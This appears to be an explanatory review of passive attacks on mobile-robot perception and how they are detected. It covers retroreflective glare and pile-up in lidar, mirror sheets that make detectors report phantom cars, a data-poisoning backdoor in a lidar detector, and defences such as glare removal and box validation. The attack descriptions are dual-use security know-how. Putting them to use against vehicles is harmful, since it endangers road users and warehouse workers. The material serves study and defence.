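# Physical spoofing of mobile-robot perception with reflective materials and printed patterns, and its detection by comparing sensors

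## How does a robot decide that the space ahead is free?

Physical spoofing of robot perception means changing a robot's surroundings so that its sensors produce a false picture of the scene. The robot may be a self-driving car, a warehouse cart or a vacuum cleaner. Spoofing uses ordinary items such as reflective strips, mirrors, floor markings and printed pictures. They contain no electronics, and the person who places them never has to touch the robot. This interferes with the robot's judgement of whether the space ahead is free to drive into, which every mobile robot makes many times a second.

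Most self-driving cars and many smaller robots rely heavily on lidar (light detection and ranging) to decide whether the space ahead is free. Lidar measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. The machines also use cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, in varying combinations.

### Timing a pulse of light

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared light and starts a clock. If the pulse meets a surface, some of the light comes back, a detector registers it, and the clock stops. Light travels at a known speed c, so the elapsed time Δt gives the distance d:

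d = cΔt / 2

The formula divides by two because the light covers the distance twice, out and back. If a wall is 10 m away, the pulse travels 20 m at roughly 300,000 km per second and returns after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A clock that ticks once per nanosecond resolves distance only to 15 cm, so the lidar chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) interpolates between ticks to resolve 1 cm.

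The clock also has to stop if nothing comes back. For a lidar with a range of 200 m, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, put the necessary wait at about 1.33 microseconds. A simple lidar treats any strong enough light of the right wavelength that arrives within this time as the echo of its last pulse.

Timing gives only the distance. The direction comes from the lidar's own mechanism. A spinning lidar, for example, takes it from its rotation angle at the moment of firing, as *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains. Distance and direction together fix a point in space, provided that the light went out and came back along one straight line, which the measurement does not test.

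Engineers call each registered reflection of a pulse a return. A return has a direction, a distance and a brightness, and the points computed from all the returns form the point cloud. One pulse can produce several returns, for instance when it clips the edge of a post and carries on to the wall behind. Most lidars then discard some of them. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial spinning lidars and found that they keep only the strongest return by default, and that driver software usually deletes points closer than some minimum distance. Both steps happen before any software looks for obstacles.

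### What different surfaces send back

Most surfaces are rough at the scale of a light wave: concrete, cloth, matt paint. They reflect diffusely, which means that they scatter the light in many directions, and a little of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle. How little depends on the material. Brilliant white plaster reflects nearly all the light that falls on it, black foam rubber about 2.4%. The difference shows up as range. The prototype that Nonaka and colleagues built detected targets of 90% reflectivity out to 120 m, and targets of 10% reflectivity reliably only to 50 m. (For a diffuse target the light that comes back falls roughly with the square of the distance, so one would expect nine times the reflectivity to buy about three times the range. The optics of the prototype limited its maximum.)

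A smooth surface produces specular reflection, in which a beam leaves at the same angle at which it arrived. If v is the direction of the incoming beam and n is a vector of length one perpendicular to the surface, the outgoing direction is v − 2(v·n)n. The part of the motion heading into the surface reverses, and the motion along the surface is unchanged. Unless the beam hits the surface head-on, it reflects away from the lidar, which then registers whatever the beam hits next, if enough light returns, or nothing. The mirror itself may barely appear in the data. Household mirrors are the extreme case, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) counts windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies among specular surfaces.

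Retroreflectors, the materials on road signs and safety vests, send light back towards its source from a wide range of angles. One design uses three small mirrors that meet at right angles like the corner of a box. Each mirror reverses one of the three components of the beam's direction, so after three bounces the light travels in exactly the opposite direction. Another design uses glass beads that focus the light onto a reflective backing. Both designs return the light in a narrow beam instead of spreading it out, so the return is far brighter than one from white paint. *Calibrated Reflectivity*, by the lidar maker Ouster, describes a brightness scale on which values from 0 to 100 cover diffuse surfaces, with 100 for a surface that reflects all light, and values from 101 to 255 cover retroreflective surfaces logarithmically.

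### Cameras, radar, sound and heat

A single camera records the colour and brightness of the light from each direction, but not distance. Software has to infer distance from the size of familiar objects, where they touch the ground, or regularities that a neural network learned in training. A stereo pair takes two images from slightly different positions and computes depth from the disparity, the shift of a scene point between the two images, which is larger for nearer points. Radar times radio waves much as lidar times light. It also measures speed directly and works well in fog, but its resolution is coarse. Ultrasonic sensors time sound waves over a few metres. In ROS (the Robot Operating System, open-source software that many research and warehouse robots run), the standard message for such a sensor holds a single distance, "valid along an arc", so the robot can tell that something is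 80 cm away but not where on the arc it is. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. A person stands out against a cold wall, but a cardboard box at room temperature hardly does. Like any single camera, a thermal camera doesn't measure distance.

### From points and pixels to a path

Driving software does this in stages. Cao and colleagues list five modules in the common open-source systems: perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Spoofing directly affects only perception, and the later modules can then work without error on a false scene.

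Perception usually includes an object detector, a neural network that draws boxes around things it has learned to recognise, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Camera detectors work on pixels. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes two families of lidar detectors. Point-based detectors classify every point and then build objects from the points. Voxel-based detectors divide space into small three-dimensional cells (voxels) and work from the features of each cell. Point-based detectors raise fewer false alarms but run slowly, so driving systems tend to use voxel-based ones. Either kind can miss an object that resembles nothing in its training data, such as a mattress on the motorway.

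An occupancy grid does not have this limitation because it does not sort objects into categories. It is a map of small cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. Each return raises the estimated probability that the cell where the light reflected is occupied and that the cells the beam crossed on the way are free. Cells beyond that point do not change.

To combine readings, the software typically stores each cell's log-odds, l = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is occupied. Each new reading then requires only an addition. Suppose the designers assign a probability of 0.7 to a cell that produced a return and 0.4 to a cell that a beam crossed. A return then adds 0.85 to the log-odds, and a crossing subtracts 0.41. A cell that starts at a probability of 0.5 reaches nearly 0.99 after five returns in a row, which take half a second with a lidar that turns ten times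 a second.

The addition is only correct if the errors of successive readings are independent. This is close enough to true for random noise, and a stray point from a raindrop disappears after three crossings. But a mirror fixed to a wall can produce the same false point in every reading, so its errors are far from independent. The fifth reading then adds no new information, but the grid still counts it in full, and the robot becomes more confident in the false point.

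The planner searches for a path that avoids the boxes and cells, and the control module turns that path into steering and braking. When no path remains, the vehicle stops. Yahia and colleagues traced this whole process on an experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. False points from mirrors contaminated the occupancy grid, produced false detections and led to emergency braking.

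### When nothing comes back

Lidar beams often produce no return, and a clear path is only one possible cause. It is the natural interpretation, at least up to the sensor's range, and it is correct for a beam pointed at open sky. Kobayashi and colleagues name other causes. The object may be too far away for its reflection to register, or its material may absorb the light, let it through or reflect it away, as infrared-absorbing fabric, transparent glass and mirrors do. A nearer object may also block the beam, in which case there is a return, but none from whatever is behind it. A dark surface near the limit of the range, a tilted mirror close by and an empty road can therefore all produce the same missing return. Petit and colleagues had already noted in 2015 that a lidar treats all such cases as "nothing", and that most of the world falls into this class for a sensor with an all-round view.

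Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*, a ROS convention, uses minus infinity for an object too close to measure, "not a number" for an invalid reading, and plus infinity for no return. This helps only if the sensor can distinguish these cases. In the ROS driver for MiR robots, which carry goods around factories and warehouses, a filter converts every reading beyond the maximum range into "no return". According to a comment in the code, such a reading could just as well be invalid.

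The next program then has to handle the infinity reading. ROS navigation software has a switch for this, but neither setting is safe in general. With the switch on, a beam without a return clears the cells in its path, so a beam deflected by a mirror can erase a real obstacle from the map. With the switch off, such beams change nothing, and a robot in a large hall may keep avoiding a spot that a person left minutes ago, because no wall behind it is close enough to produce a return. A point cloud usually doesn't record missing returns at all, because it lists only the places from which light came back.

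### Three errors and a passive attacker

A deception can produce three kinds of error. A phantom is an obstacle that the system reports where nothing stands. It makes the vehicle brake or swerve for no reason, which is dangerous mainly when somebody is driving close behind. A hidden obstacle is a real one that the system fails to report, so the vehicle may drive straight into it. A wrong distance means that the system reports a real obstacle too near or too far away. The last two can overlap. If the system places a barrier 20 m behind its true position, the true position looks free to the planner, which is as bad as a hidden obstacle until the vehicle gets close. A designer can't tune all these errors away, because a detector that needs less evidence to report an obstacle will miss fewer real ones but report more phantoms.

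A passive attack changes only what the sensor's surroundings look like and emits no signal. The attacker in Yahia and colleagues' study can place objects in the environment before the vehicle arrives and knows roughly how lidars work and where cars carry them. This attacker has no access to the vehicle, its software or its data, and can judge success only by watching whether the car brakes or swerves. Kobayashi and colleagues also rule out access to the vehicle, but their attacker knows the lidar's specifications and can practice on a detector similar to the target's. This difference matters when comparing results, because a deception tuned against one detector may not work on another.

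### Why research moved from lasers to mirrors

The first attacks on automotive lidar were active. Petit and colleagues received the pulses of an ibeo LUX 3 and sent them back with cheap commodity hardware. The lidar, which faced a wall one metre away, then reported echoes at 20 and 50 m. These tests took place indoors, and the false points always lay farther away than the attacker's device, which limits the harm. In 2017, Shin and colleagues created false points nearer than the attacker's device. The pulses of their lidar, a Velodyne VLP-16, were predictable, so a false pulse could arrive early. They also used a strong light to blind the lidar completely in one direction.

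Cao and colleagues hid obstacles from a lidar by sending it false pulses. The lidar kept only the strongest return, so the false echoes replaced the real ones from the obstacle. The minimum-distance filter then deleted the false echoes because they appeared too close to the sensor. With the vehicle moving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%.

Nearly all of this work concerned the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine lidars and found that the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape, such as a car. Most newer models randomise when they fire, so an attacker cannot predict when a false pulse should arrive. Some instead use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in a pattern, probably a pair with a varying interval, and rejects light that does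 not match. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), manufacturers introduced these features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, and so the protection they give against attacks is uneven. When Sato and Hayakawa's team fired unsynchronised pulses, one lidar with random timing registered 28 false points, another registered 19,182, and the lidar with fingerprinting registered 113.

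Erasing an obstacle is easier than drawing one, because the false points can land anywhere. A flood of rapid pulses could still remove enough points to hide five cars from newer lidars, though fingerprinting made it less effective. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, then adapted the flood to remove at least 96% of the points in the targeted region even from lidars with fingerprinting, and they aimed at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 m away. Nonaka and colleagues have since added a second secret, the ratio of the two pulses' strengths. In their test, this preserved 73% of the points under an attack that otherwise removed all of them, but they tested only one attack and applied the check afterwards to recorded data. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) recommends lidars with randomised pulses as an effective defence, but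 this recommendation concerns injected points, for which the evidence supports it.

Better lidars have therefore made some laser attacks much harder but have not ended them, and the remaining ones require equipment and skill. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor among the requirements for creating false points, all difficult to sustain against a moving vehicle. Someone also has to be present to operate the laser, whereas a mirror or a sheet of foil can stay in place for hours after the person who put it there has left.

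A second advantage of passive methods is that they can get past fingerprinting, because a mirror returns the lidar's own light. Both pulses of a pair take the same detour and lose the same fraction of their strength, so the interval between them and the ratio of their strengths stay correct. The lidar accepts the pulses because fingerprinting checks which laser the light came from and cannot establish whether it travelled in a straight line.

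## What does a retroreflective strip do to a lidar?

A retroreflective strip sends the pulse straight back to the lidar, so the geometry behind d = cΔt / 2 is correct, but the strip can return too much light. A receiver sensitive enough to detect a dark coat at the far end of its range may get thousands of times more light than it needs from a strip on a shelf or a safety vest. The excess light causes errors inside the lidar, which may measure the distance to the strip wrongly, usually by centimetres. It may also report false points beside the strip, which can create a phantom object or hide a person.

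### A wrong distance to the strip

A receiver saturates when the light reaches the highest level it can register, and more light no longer changes the reading. In a lidar that amplifies the detector's current, the amplifier flattens the top of a strong pulse. A strong pulse also crosses the detection threshold sooner than a weak one of the same shape, which makes the object appear too near. Software can use the pulse's strength to correct this error, but a saturated receiver can't measure that strength.

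Many newer lidars count single photons instead. Their detectors, single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), respond to one photon with a burst of current and then have to switch off for several nanoseconds to reset. This pause, called the dead time, is about 11 ns for the ADS6311, a commercial lidar sensor from Adaps Photonics (Jungerman, Sadekar et al., 2026, *VisionSIM*). The lidar fires many pulses, sorts the detected photons into time bins, and calculates the distance from the peak of the resulting histogram.

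With a weak return, most pulses produce no detection, and the occasional detected photon can come from any part of the pulse, so the histogram reproduces the pulse's shape. With a strong return, a photon from the front of the pulse almost always arrives first, and the detector cannot register the rest. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (Gump, Henley and colleagues, 2026) explains that this effect, called photon pile-up, makes the histogram's peak narrower and earlier and leaves too few photons in it.

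If λᵢ is the average number of photons that reach the detector in bin i per pulse, the probability of a detection in that bin is

qᵢ = (1 − e^(−λᵢ)) · e^(−Λᵢ)

where Λᵢ is the sum of the averages for all bins within one dead time before bin i. The first factor is the probability that at least one photon arrives in the bin. The second is the probability that none arrived shortly before and switched the detector off.

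Suppose a pulse spreads evenly over four bins. If the return contains 0.04 photons per pulse on average, the four bins fill almost equally and the mean lies in the middle. If it contains 20 photons, five per bin, the first bin registers a photon in 99.3% of the pulses and the second in only 0.7%, so the mean moves about one and a half bins earlier. A bin in the ADS6311 lasts 754 picoseconds, which corresponds to 11 cm of distance, so the strip would appear about 17 cm too near. It would also appear far too dim, because the detector counts only one photon out of 20.

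Pile-up can shift the mean no earlier than the front edge of the pulse, so for a pulse of a few nanoseconds the error stays within a few decimetres. The error is in the safer direction because it makes the strip appear nearer, so the robot stops a little early.

### False points beside the strip

A lens should focus the light from one direction onto one pixel, but some of the light bounces between the lens and the sensor or scatters off the lens surfaces and lands on other pixels. Gump and colleagues call this internal-multipath glare, and lidar engineers call it blooming. It happens with light from every surface in the scene, but normally the stray light is too faint to register. The stray light from a retroreflector can be stronger than the light a neighbouring pixel receives from its own part of the scene.

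The detour inside the lens is too short to affect the timing, so the neighbouring pixel measures the distance to the strip. The lidar combines this distance with that pixel's own viewing direction, which produces a halo of false points around the strip, all at about the strip's distance. In the ADS6311, which switches on six rows of pixels at a time, the halo is a horizontal band. The glare is too faint to cause pile-up, so the false points can show the strip's distance more accurately than the points on the strip do.

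Gump and colleagues write the effect as a linear sum:

y(u, t) = Σ a(u, u′) · x(u′, t) + η

Here x is the light that each pixel u′ should receive at time t, y is the light that pixel u actually receives, η is background noise, and a(u, u′) is the share of the light meant for u′ that ends up on u. These shares depend only on the lidar. A larger retroreflector produces more glare because each pixel it fills contributes, but even one that filled a single pixel caused false points next to it. The retroreflector's colour made almost no difference.

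The halo's effect on a robot depends on what is around the strip. If the space beside the strip is empty, or a wall stands further back, the false points form a phantom object. Gump and colleagues give the example of overhead road signs that appear as a wall across a motorway. If a person stands beside the strip at the same distance from the lidar, their points merge with the halo, and an object detector may no longer recognise their shape.

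The worst case occurs when a person is closer to the robot than the strip is. If the glare is stronger than the light reflected from the person's dark coat, a lidar that keeps only the strongest return reports the strip's distance in the person's direction. An occupancy grid then marks the person's position as free, and each new reading raises the probability it assigns to that error, as happens with a fixed mirror.

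Older lidars largely avoided the problem because of how they were built. The Velodyne HDL-64E, a spinning lidar, had separate optics for its groups of detectors and switched on only one detector per group at a time. This made the lidar large and expensive, and manufacturers are now moving to compact sensors in which many pixels share one lens. Gump and colleagues note that the best-known public driving datasets come from the older designs and contain little glare. A detection model trained on them therefore has few examples of blooming to learn from.

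### Removing glare before the point cloud exists

After the lidar reduces its measurements to points, a false point looks like any other and may even be brighter than a real one. Gump and colleagues therefore remove glare earlier, while the lidar still has several candidate echoes for each pixel.

Their software finds up to three peaks in each pixel's histogram and corrects them for pile-up. A narrow peak indicates a strong return, so the software works out the true strength from the peak's width, and the shift in time from the strength. It then uses the corrected peaks and the shares a(u, u′) to calculate how much glare each echo should contain. The team had measured these shares in advance by switching off the laser and lighting the lidar from 49 directions with an infrared torch that had a tiny opening.

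The last step compares the predicted glare with the photons that the lidar counted. If Y is the count after N pulses, the software computes the binomial probability P(Y) of that count under the assumption that glare was its only source. The confidence that the echo contains a real surface is

C = −ln P(Y)

or zero if the count is below the predicted glare. For example, suppose the software expects 20 photons of glare in 1,000 pulses. A count of 22 gives a confidence of about 2.6, and a count of 60 gives about 30. For each pixel the software keeps the echo with the highest confidence, even if another one is brighter.

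The team tested the method indoors on the ADS6311 with a stop sign, a number plate, traffic cones, a traffic drum and a safety vest. They then covered the retroreflective parts with black paper and tape and measured again to get the correct depths for comparison. The method removed much of the glare while preserving the real surfaces. In the hardest scene, a black mannequin representing a child stood at the same distance as a stop sign and a drum, and the method still recovered the mannequin. A neural network trained on simulated signs had trouble with less regular shapes such as the cones and the vest.

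An older method for removing glare from photographs shows why the pile-up correction matters. It treats each moment of the recording as a still picture and subtracts the glare from it. The method worked when a filter weakened the laser by a factor of 10,000. Without the filter, pile-up moved the sign's own light to an earlier moment than its glare, so the method subtracted the glare from the wrong picture. The filter is impractical because it leaves ordinary surfaces too faint to measure.

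The method needs no information about the retroreflector's shape, so it should work as well on a strip put up on purpose as on a road sign. But it can only choose among echoes that the lidar has detected, so it cannot recover a person's echo that glare has completely masked. Gump and colleagues have not yet tested it in outdoor traffic, where sunlight adds background noise, and they expect that dust, condensation or scratches on the lens could make the stored glare measurements inaccurate.

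### A stop sign and its simulated twin

Developers test much of their driving software in simulation, and common simulators treat lidar as a noiseless rangefinder. A robot can therefore pass every simulated test without encountering a bloomed strip. Jungerman and colleagues' simulator, VisionSIM, instead models the sensor's measurements photon by photon.

To check the simulator, they recorded a retroreflective stop sign in front of black canvas in a lab with an ADS6311, then rebuilt the scene in 3D software. The simulator learned the shape of the laser pulse from recordings of the canvas alone, and they added the dead time and a glare pattern they had measured with an infrared torch. Including the pulse shape, pile-up and glare reduced the root-mean-square error of the simulated depths, a measure that gives large errors extra weight, by about 1.53 m.

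An improvement this large is hard to explain by pile-up, which shifts the sign's measured position by decimetres at most. Glare probably accounts for a large part of the improvement, because it can replace the background's distance with the sign's across a whole band of pixels.

The test confirms that the two mechanisms can reproduce a real lidar's response to a real sign. It is weaker evidence about other lidars. Jungerman and colleagues tested one device in a few scenes, took the glare pattern from that device, and set the sign's brightness by hand because the simulator has no model of retroreflectors. Their result is also not independent of the glare-removal study, since the two teams share members and used the same type of sensor. Neither study put the lidar on a robot.

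### What safety scanners allow for

Industry has dealt with retroreflectors for years, because warehouses and factories are full of them. Automated carts there often carry a safety laser scanner, a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane and stops the vehicle when something enters a set zone, the protective field. In SICK's *S3000 Safety laser scanners* (2025), the manual for one such scanner, the company warns that a retroreflector less than 1 m from the boundary of the field can dazzle the scanner and impair detection. The advice is to avoid such retroreflectors. Anyone who mounts one there anyway has to enlarge the field by 200 mm. (A separate warning concerns mirror-like objects inside the field, which can blank out part of it.)

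For a vehicle, the manual gives the width of the field as

S_B = F_B + 2(Z_G + Z_R + Z_F)

F_B is the width of the vehicle, Z_G a general allowance of 100 mm, Z_R the allowance for errors caused by reflection, and Z_F an allowance for feet that could get under a low vehicle. A cart 800 mm wide with little ground clearance, for which Z_F is 150 mm, needs a field 800 + 2(100 + 150) = 1,300 mm wide. With a retroreflector near the boundary, Z_R is 200 mm and the width grows to 1,700 mm. Z_R counts twice in the width because the cart needs the allowance on both sides, but only once in the length.

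Another SICK manual requires an allowance Z_R of 350 mm whenever a retroreflector lies within 6 m. Its formula, S_B = F_B + 2(TZ + Z_R + Z_F), uses a tolerance TZ in place of Z_G. Because the formula doubles Z_R, the allowance widens the field by 700 mm regardless of TZ. In a narrow aisle, this can bring the shelves into the field and make the cart stop. The difference between the manuals also suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the receiver.

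A larger field only helps if the scanner might otherwise place a person too far away or detect them too late. Pile-up has the opposite effect, so it can't be the reason for the allowance. More likely, the allowance is for cases where a person is in front of a retroreflector and the scanner misjudges or loses the person's return. This is also the dangerous case with blooming, although a safety scanner and a sensor with thousands of pixels may fail for different reasons.

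The allowances are good evidence that the effect matters in practice, but they protect poorly against an attacker because engineers set the field size when they plan the installation, based on the retroreflectors they know about. If somebody later sticks a strip on a rack beside the route, the field stays the same size.

### Little testing as an attack

None of these sources reports putting a retroreflective strip in front of a moving robot and recording whether it braked, swerved or drove on. Two studies of deliberate deception come close, but one used objects that were not retroreflective and the other was done entirely on a computer.

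In 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues hid a car from a lidar detector by placing a few objects near it (*Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*). By "reflective surface" they mean any surface that returns laser light, including cardboard, and the attack does not depend on brightness. The detector recognises a car by the arrangement of its points, and a few extra points in the wrong places can distort the outline enough to push the detector's confidence below its threshold.

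The attack hid the car in up to 93% of cases on 200 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of road recordings. For the physical test, the team hovered two drones near a car, one with a piece of cardboard hanging from it, and drove towards the car at about 2 m/s in a vehicle with a lidar on its roof. Each drone added only three to five points. The detector missed the car in 88.5% of 801 frames. The miss rate was close to 100% at 25 to 30 m and fell to about 80% at 5 to 10 m, where the car produces more points.

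These tests measured only the detector and included no driving software that had to decide whether to brake. The car's points were still in the point cloud, so an occupancy grid would have marked its position as occupied. A vehicle that plans only from the detector's boxes is far more vulnerable. Retraining the detector to resist the attack cut the success rate to 34%, but a more extensive search for positions raised it to 59%.

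*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) mentions retroreflective material explicitly, but only as a proposal. The attack it describes is a backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training data. Some cars in the training recordings carry an unusual object, which the detector learns to associate with cars. If a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the same object, the detector reports them as a car. All the training labels are correct, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong.

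Parsons and Li simulated the object by inserting a cluster of points into KITTI recordings. They altered 16 of 3,260 training frames, about 0.5%. The detector, PointPillars, then reported 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists with the cluster as cars and missed another 26%. When they replaced the optimised cluster with a random one of the same size and density, also used in training, the figures were 42% and 58%. The detector therefore misclassified or missed nearly everyone with either cluster, and optimising the shape mainly increased the share it reported as cars. Without a test on a detector trained on clean data, it's unclear how much of this was due to the backdoor and how much to placing a dense ball of points on a person.

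The advantage of the optimised cluster was also less clear on a second detector, SECOND, even though Parsons and Li altered 10% of the training frames and applied looser criteria for success. The random cluster produced more false cars than the optimised one, 56.5% against 47.5%. The optimised cluster produced more only when they excluded the less confident detections, 25.5% against 8%.

Parsons and Li suggest retroreflective film as a possible material for a physical version, arguing that it would be hard to filter out because ordinary road signs already saturate the lidar throughout the KITTI dataset. But they did not build one, and their optimisation changed only the positions of the points, not their brightness. A real retroreflector would produce a less tidy cluster of points. In a lidar prone to blooming, it would add a halo of false points around the pedestrian, which could strengthen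 the attack or ruin the pattern that the detector had learned.

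## Why can a reflective sheet on the ground be detected as a car?

A mirror-like sheet lying flat on the road sends almost no light back to the lidar, unlike a retroreflective strip, which sends back too much. The beams arrive at a shallow angle and the sheet reflects them onwards and upwards, leaving a gap in the point cloud where the road surface should be. Kobayashi and colleagues found that some detectors report a car in that gap, and they named the attack Shadow Hack.

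### Why a gap can look like a car

Real objects leave gaps too. The beams that hit a parked car cannot reach the road behind it, so the point cloud contains a lidar shadow, an area without points. For a lidar at height h and an object of height H at distance x, the shadow on flat ground ends at the distance

D = xh / (h − H)

The lidar that recorded KITTI stood 1.73 m above the ground. A car 1.5 m tall and 10 m away would hide the road behind it out to about 75 m from the lidar.

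A neural network trained to detect cars learns any pattern that regularly accompanies them in its training data. Nearly all cars come with a shadow, a region of the point cloud with no points. Some labelled cars in KITTI lie entirely in shadow. Kobayashi and colleagues counted the points inside the labelled boxes and found none in 332 of 28,242 cars, and ten or fewer in 2,820, about a tenth. The annotators could see camera images alongside the point clouds and had instructions to label every object, even a fully hidden one. Training penalises the network for missing such a car, and when the box contains no points, the network can only learn to respond to what surrounds the box.

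PointPillars, the detector that Kobayashi and colleagues tested most, divides the scene into vertical columns. It computes features only for the columns that contain points, about 3% of them according to *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, Ziglar and colleagues, 2020), and fills the rest of its feature map with zeros. Later layers process each column together with its neighbours, so they can respond to a patch of zeros bordered by road as they would to any other pattern. A zero can mean that beams passed through the space without hitting anything, or that no beam reached it. Hu and colleagues point out that a network has difficulty telling these cases apart if its only input is points.

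Evidence of this weakness appeared before anyone used it for an attack. To find which points mattered for detection, Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, deleted random groups of points from KITTI recordings, thousands of times per recording, and measured how well a detector still found each object. PointPillars detected some cars in empty boxes, and the team traced these detections to "distinctive cutouts on the ground". Even after they removed every point inside the detected boxes, the detector's average confidence did not fall to zero.

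### Simulated tests

Kobayashi and colleagues ran most of their tests in AWSIM, a simulator for the Autoware driving system, and modelled the sheet as a surface that returns no points. This is a fair approximation, because when they tested a real mirror sheet with five lidars at up to 14 m, it removed on average between 96.5% and 99.8% of the points that asphalt returned. Infrared-blocking film and infrared-absorbing cloth worked on only some of the lidars.

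They recorded ten frames at each one-metre step from 1 to 30 m and counted a frame as a success if the detector reported an object on the sheet. All three detectors were trained on KITTI.

| Detector | Lidar | Distances with about 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | OS1-64 | 11–21 m |
| PointPillars | VLS-128 | 4–12 m and 21–30 m |
| PointPillars | Pandar 40P | 11–27 m |
| SECOND-IoU | OS1-64 | 8–23 m |
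| PointRCNN | OS1-64 | none |

The detectors reported any object with a confidence of at least 0.1, the software's default. This threshold is low, and the study gives no results for a higher one.

The distances vary between lidars because each lidar's scan lines fall on the road at different intervals. The team had tuned the sheet for the OS1-64. The VLS-128's lines are much closer together between 14 and 18 m, and the attack failed there. PointPillars seems to respond to a particular pattern of missing lines rather than to any gap in the scan of the road. Very close to the vehicle, none of the OS1-64's scan lines fall on the ground, so there can be no gap, and the phantom disappeared at 9 m.

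With the OS1-64, PointPillars detected the phantom in over 90% of frames between 12 and 19 m in all five simulated street scenes. Moving the vehicle sideways made little difference, and raising the lidar moved the effective range further out.

Results were less uniform in *Shadow Hack*, a preliminary 2024 study by Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, which counted any phantom car in the lane within a normal stopping distance as a success. PointPillars reported one in every frame on an empty plain, but in an average of only 58% of frames across ten city scenes, with a range of 4% to 100%. The team suspected that surrounding objects interfered. The two studies are hard to compare because *Shadow Hack* used a fixed shape, a stationary lidar and a different measure of success.

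A vehicle at 60 km/h covers the stretch from 21 to 11 m in 0.6 seconds, or about six scans of a lidar that turns ten times a second. Driving software that tracks an object over several scans before acting might ignore such a brief phantom, and the 2024 study suggested tracking as a possible defence. But the phantom first appears inside the braking distance, which the later study puts at 27 m for this speed, so a vehicle that did react would have to brake hard. The 2024 study mentions runs with Autoware to see whether a vehicle would stop, but neither study reports results from such a test.

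### Outdoor tests

For the physical test, Kobayashi and colleagues put a mirror sheet on a road on private land and recorded 50 frames at each of five distances with an OS1-64. The success criterion was the same as in the simulation. The paper's abstract and text disagree slightly about SECOND-IoU, so these figures come from its results table:

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
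| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack therefore works with a real sheet and a real lidar, but over a shorter range than in the simulation, especially against SECOND-IoU. The team attributes the shorter range to noise in the real measurements. Fifty frames of a motionless scene are closer to one trial than to 50. The percentages show that the phantom was stable in this scene, but they don't measure how often a sheet would work on other roads.

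Water droplets on the sheet scattered enough light back to the lidar to spoil the gap. The team expects wind, dirt and the weight of passing vehicles to cause problems too.

### How much depends on the labels

PointPillars models trained on two other public datasets, nuScenes and Lyft, did not detect the sheet as a car. This could have many causes, since the datasets differ in their lidars, cities and vehicles. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore relabelled KITTI under a rule similar to the one they attribute to nuScenes, which labels only objects that contain lidar points, and trained PointPillars again. The attack became much less effective. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because only the labels changed.

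Their description of nuScenes is not quite right. In *Far3Det*, Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues (2022) found that 15.6% of the labelled objects in the nuScenes training set contain no lidar points. Annotators placed these labels using camera images or by interpolating between earlier and later frames. The standard nuScenes evaluation ignores them. If the training software also ignored them, the detector would never have learned from an empty box. A similar filter in *GeoPillars* (2026) counts only cars within 50 m that have at least five lidar points, which leaves 42,705 of the 83,179 car labels in its nuScenes sample.

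PointRCNN was trained on the same KITTI labels but never reported a phantom, so the labels are also not the whole explanation. PointRCNN is a point-based detector, so it has no points from which to build a box in an empty patch of road.

Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the attack remains a concern because developers need labels for hidden cars, so that a vehicle can keep track of a car that briefly disappears behind a lorry. But developers could keep these labels for tracking and leave them out when they train a detector on single scans. The relabelling experiment comes close to this, but it doesn't show how many real but barely visible cars the retrained detector would miss.

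### BBValidator

The team's own defence, BBValidator, leaves the detector unchanged and checks its output:

1. The detector reports its boxes as usual.
2. BBValidator raises the bottom of each box slightly, so that points from the road surface do not count.
3. It counts the points that remain inside the box.
4. If the count is below a threshold, it discards the box as a shadow.

The team tested this on 111 frames in which the attack had succeeded. With the bottom of the box raised by 5 cm, a threshold of eight points removed every phantom. When the bottom was not raised, the threshold had to be 19 because the box still contained some road points. The team found these settings using the same 111 frames, so the 100% success rate shows that suitable settings exist but doesn't show whether they would work as well on new recordings.

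The defence had almost no measured effect on average precision, a score that combines how many real cars a detector finds with how many false ones it reports. The score was 77.2881% on KITTI without the defence, and the defence changed it by between −0.0004 and +0.0128 percentage points across all the settings tested.

This probably understates how many real cars would be missed. A threshold of 19 discards every car with ten or fewer points, which is a tenth of the labelled cars in KITTI, but KITTI's usual scoring ignores cars that are very small in the image or almost entirely hidden. The threshold is harder to choose because distant cars return fewer points. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) reports that the average number of points in a KITTI car's box falls from 4,858 for the nearest cars to 36 for the farthest, and a partly hidden car has fewer still. A threshold that decreased with distance would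 make sense here, since the phantoms appear at close range, where an unobstructed car returns hundreds of points.

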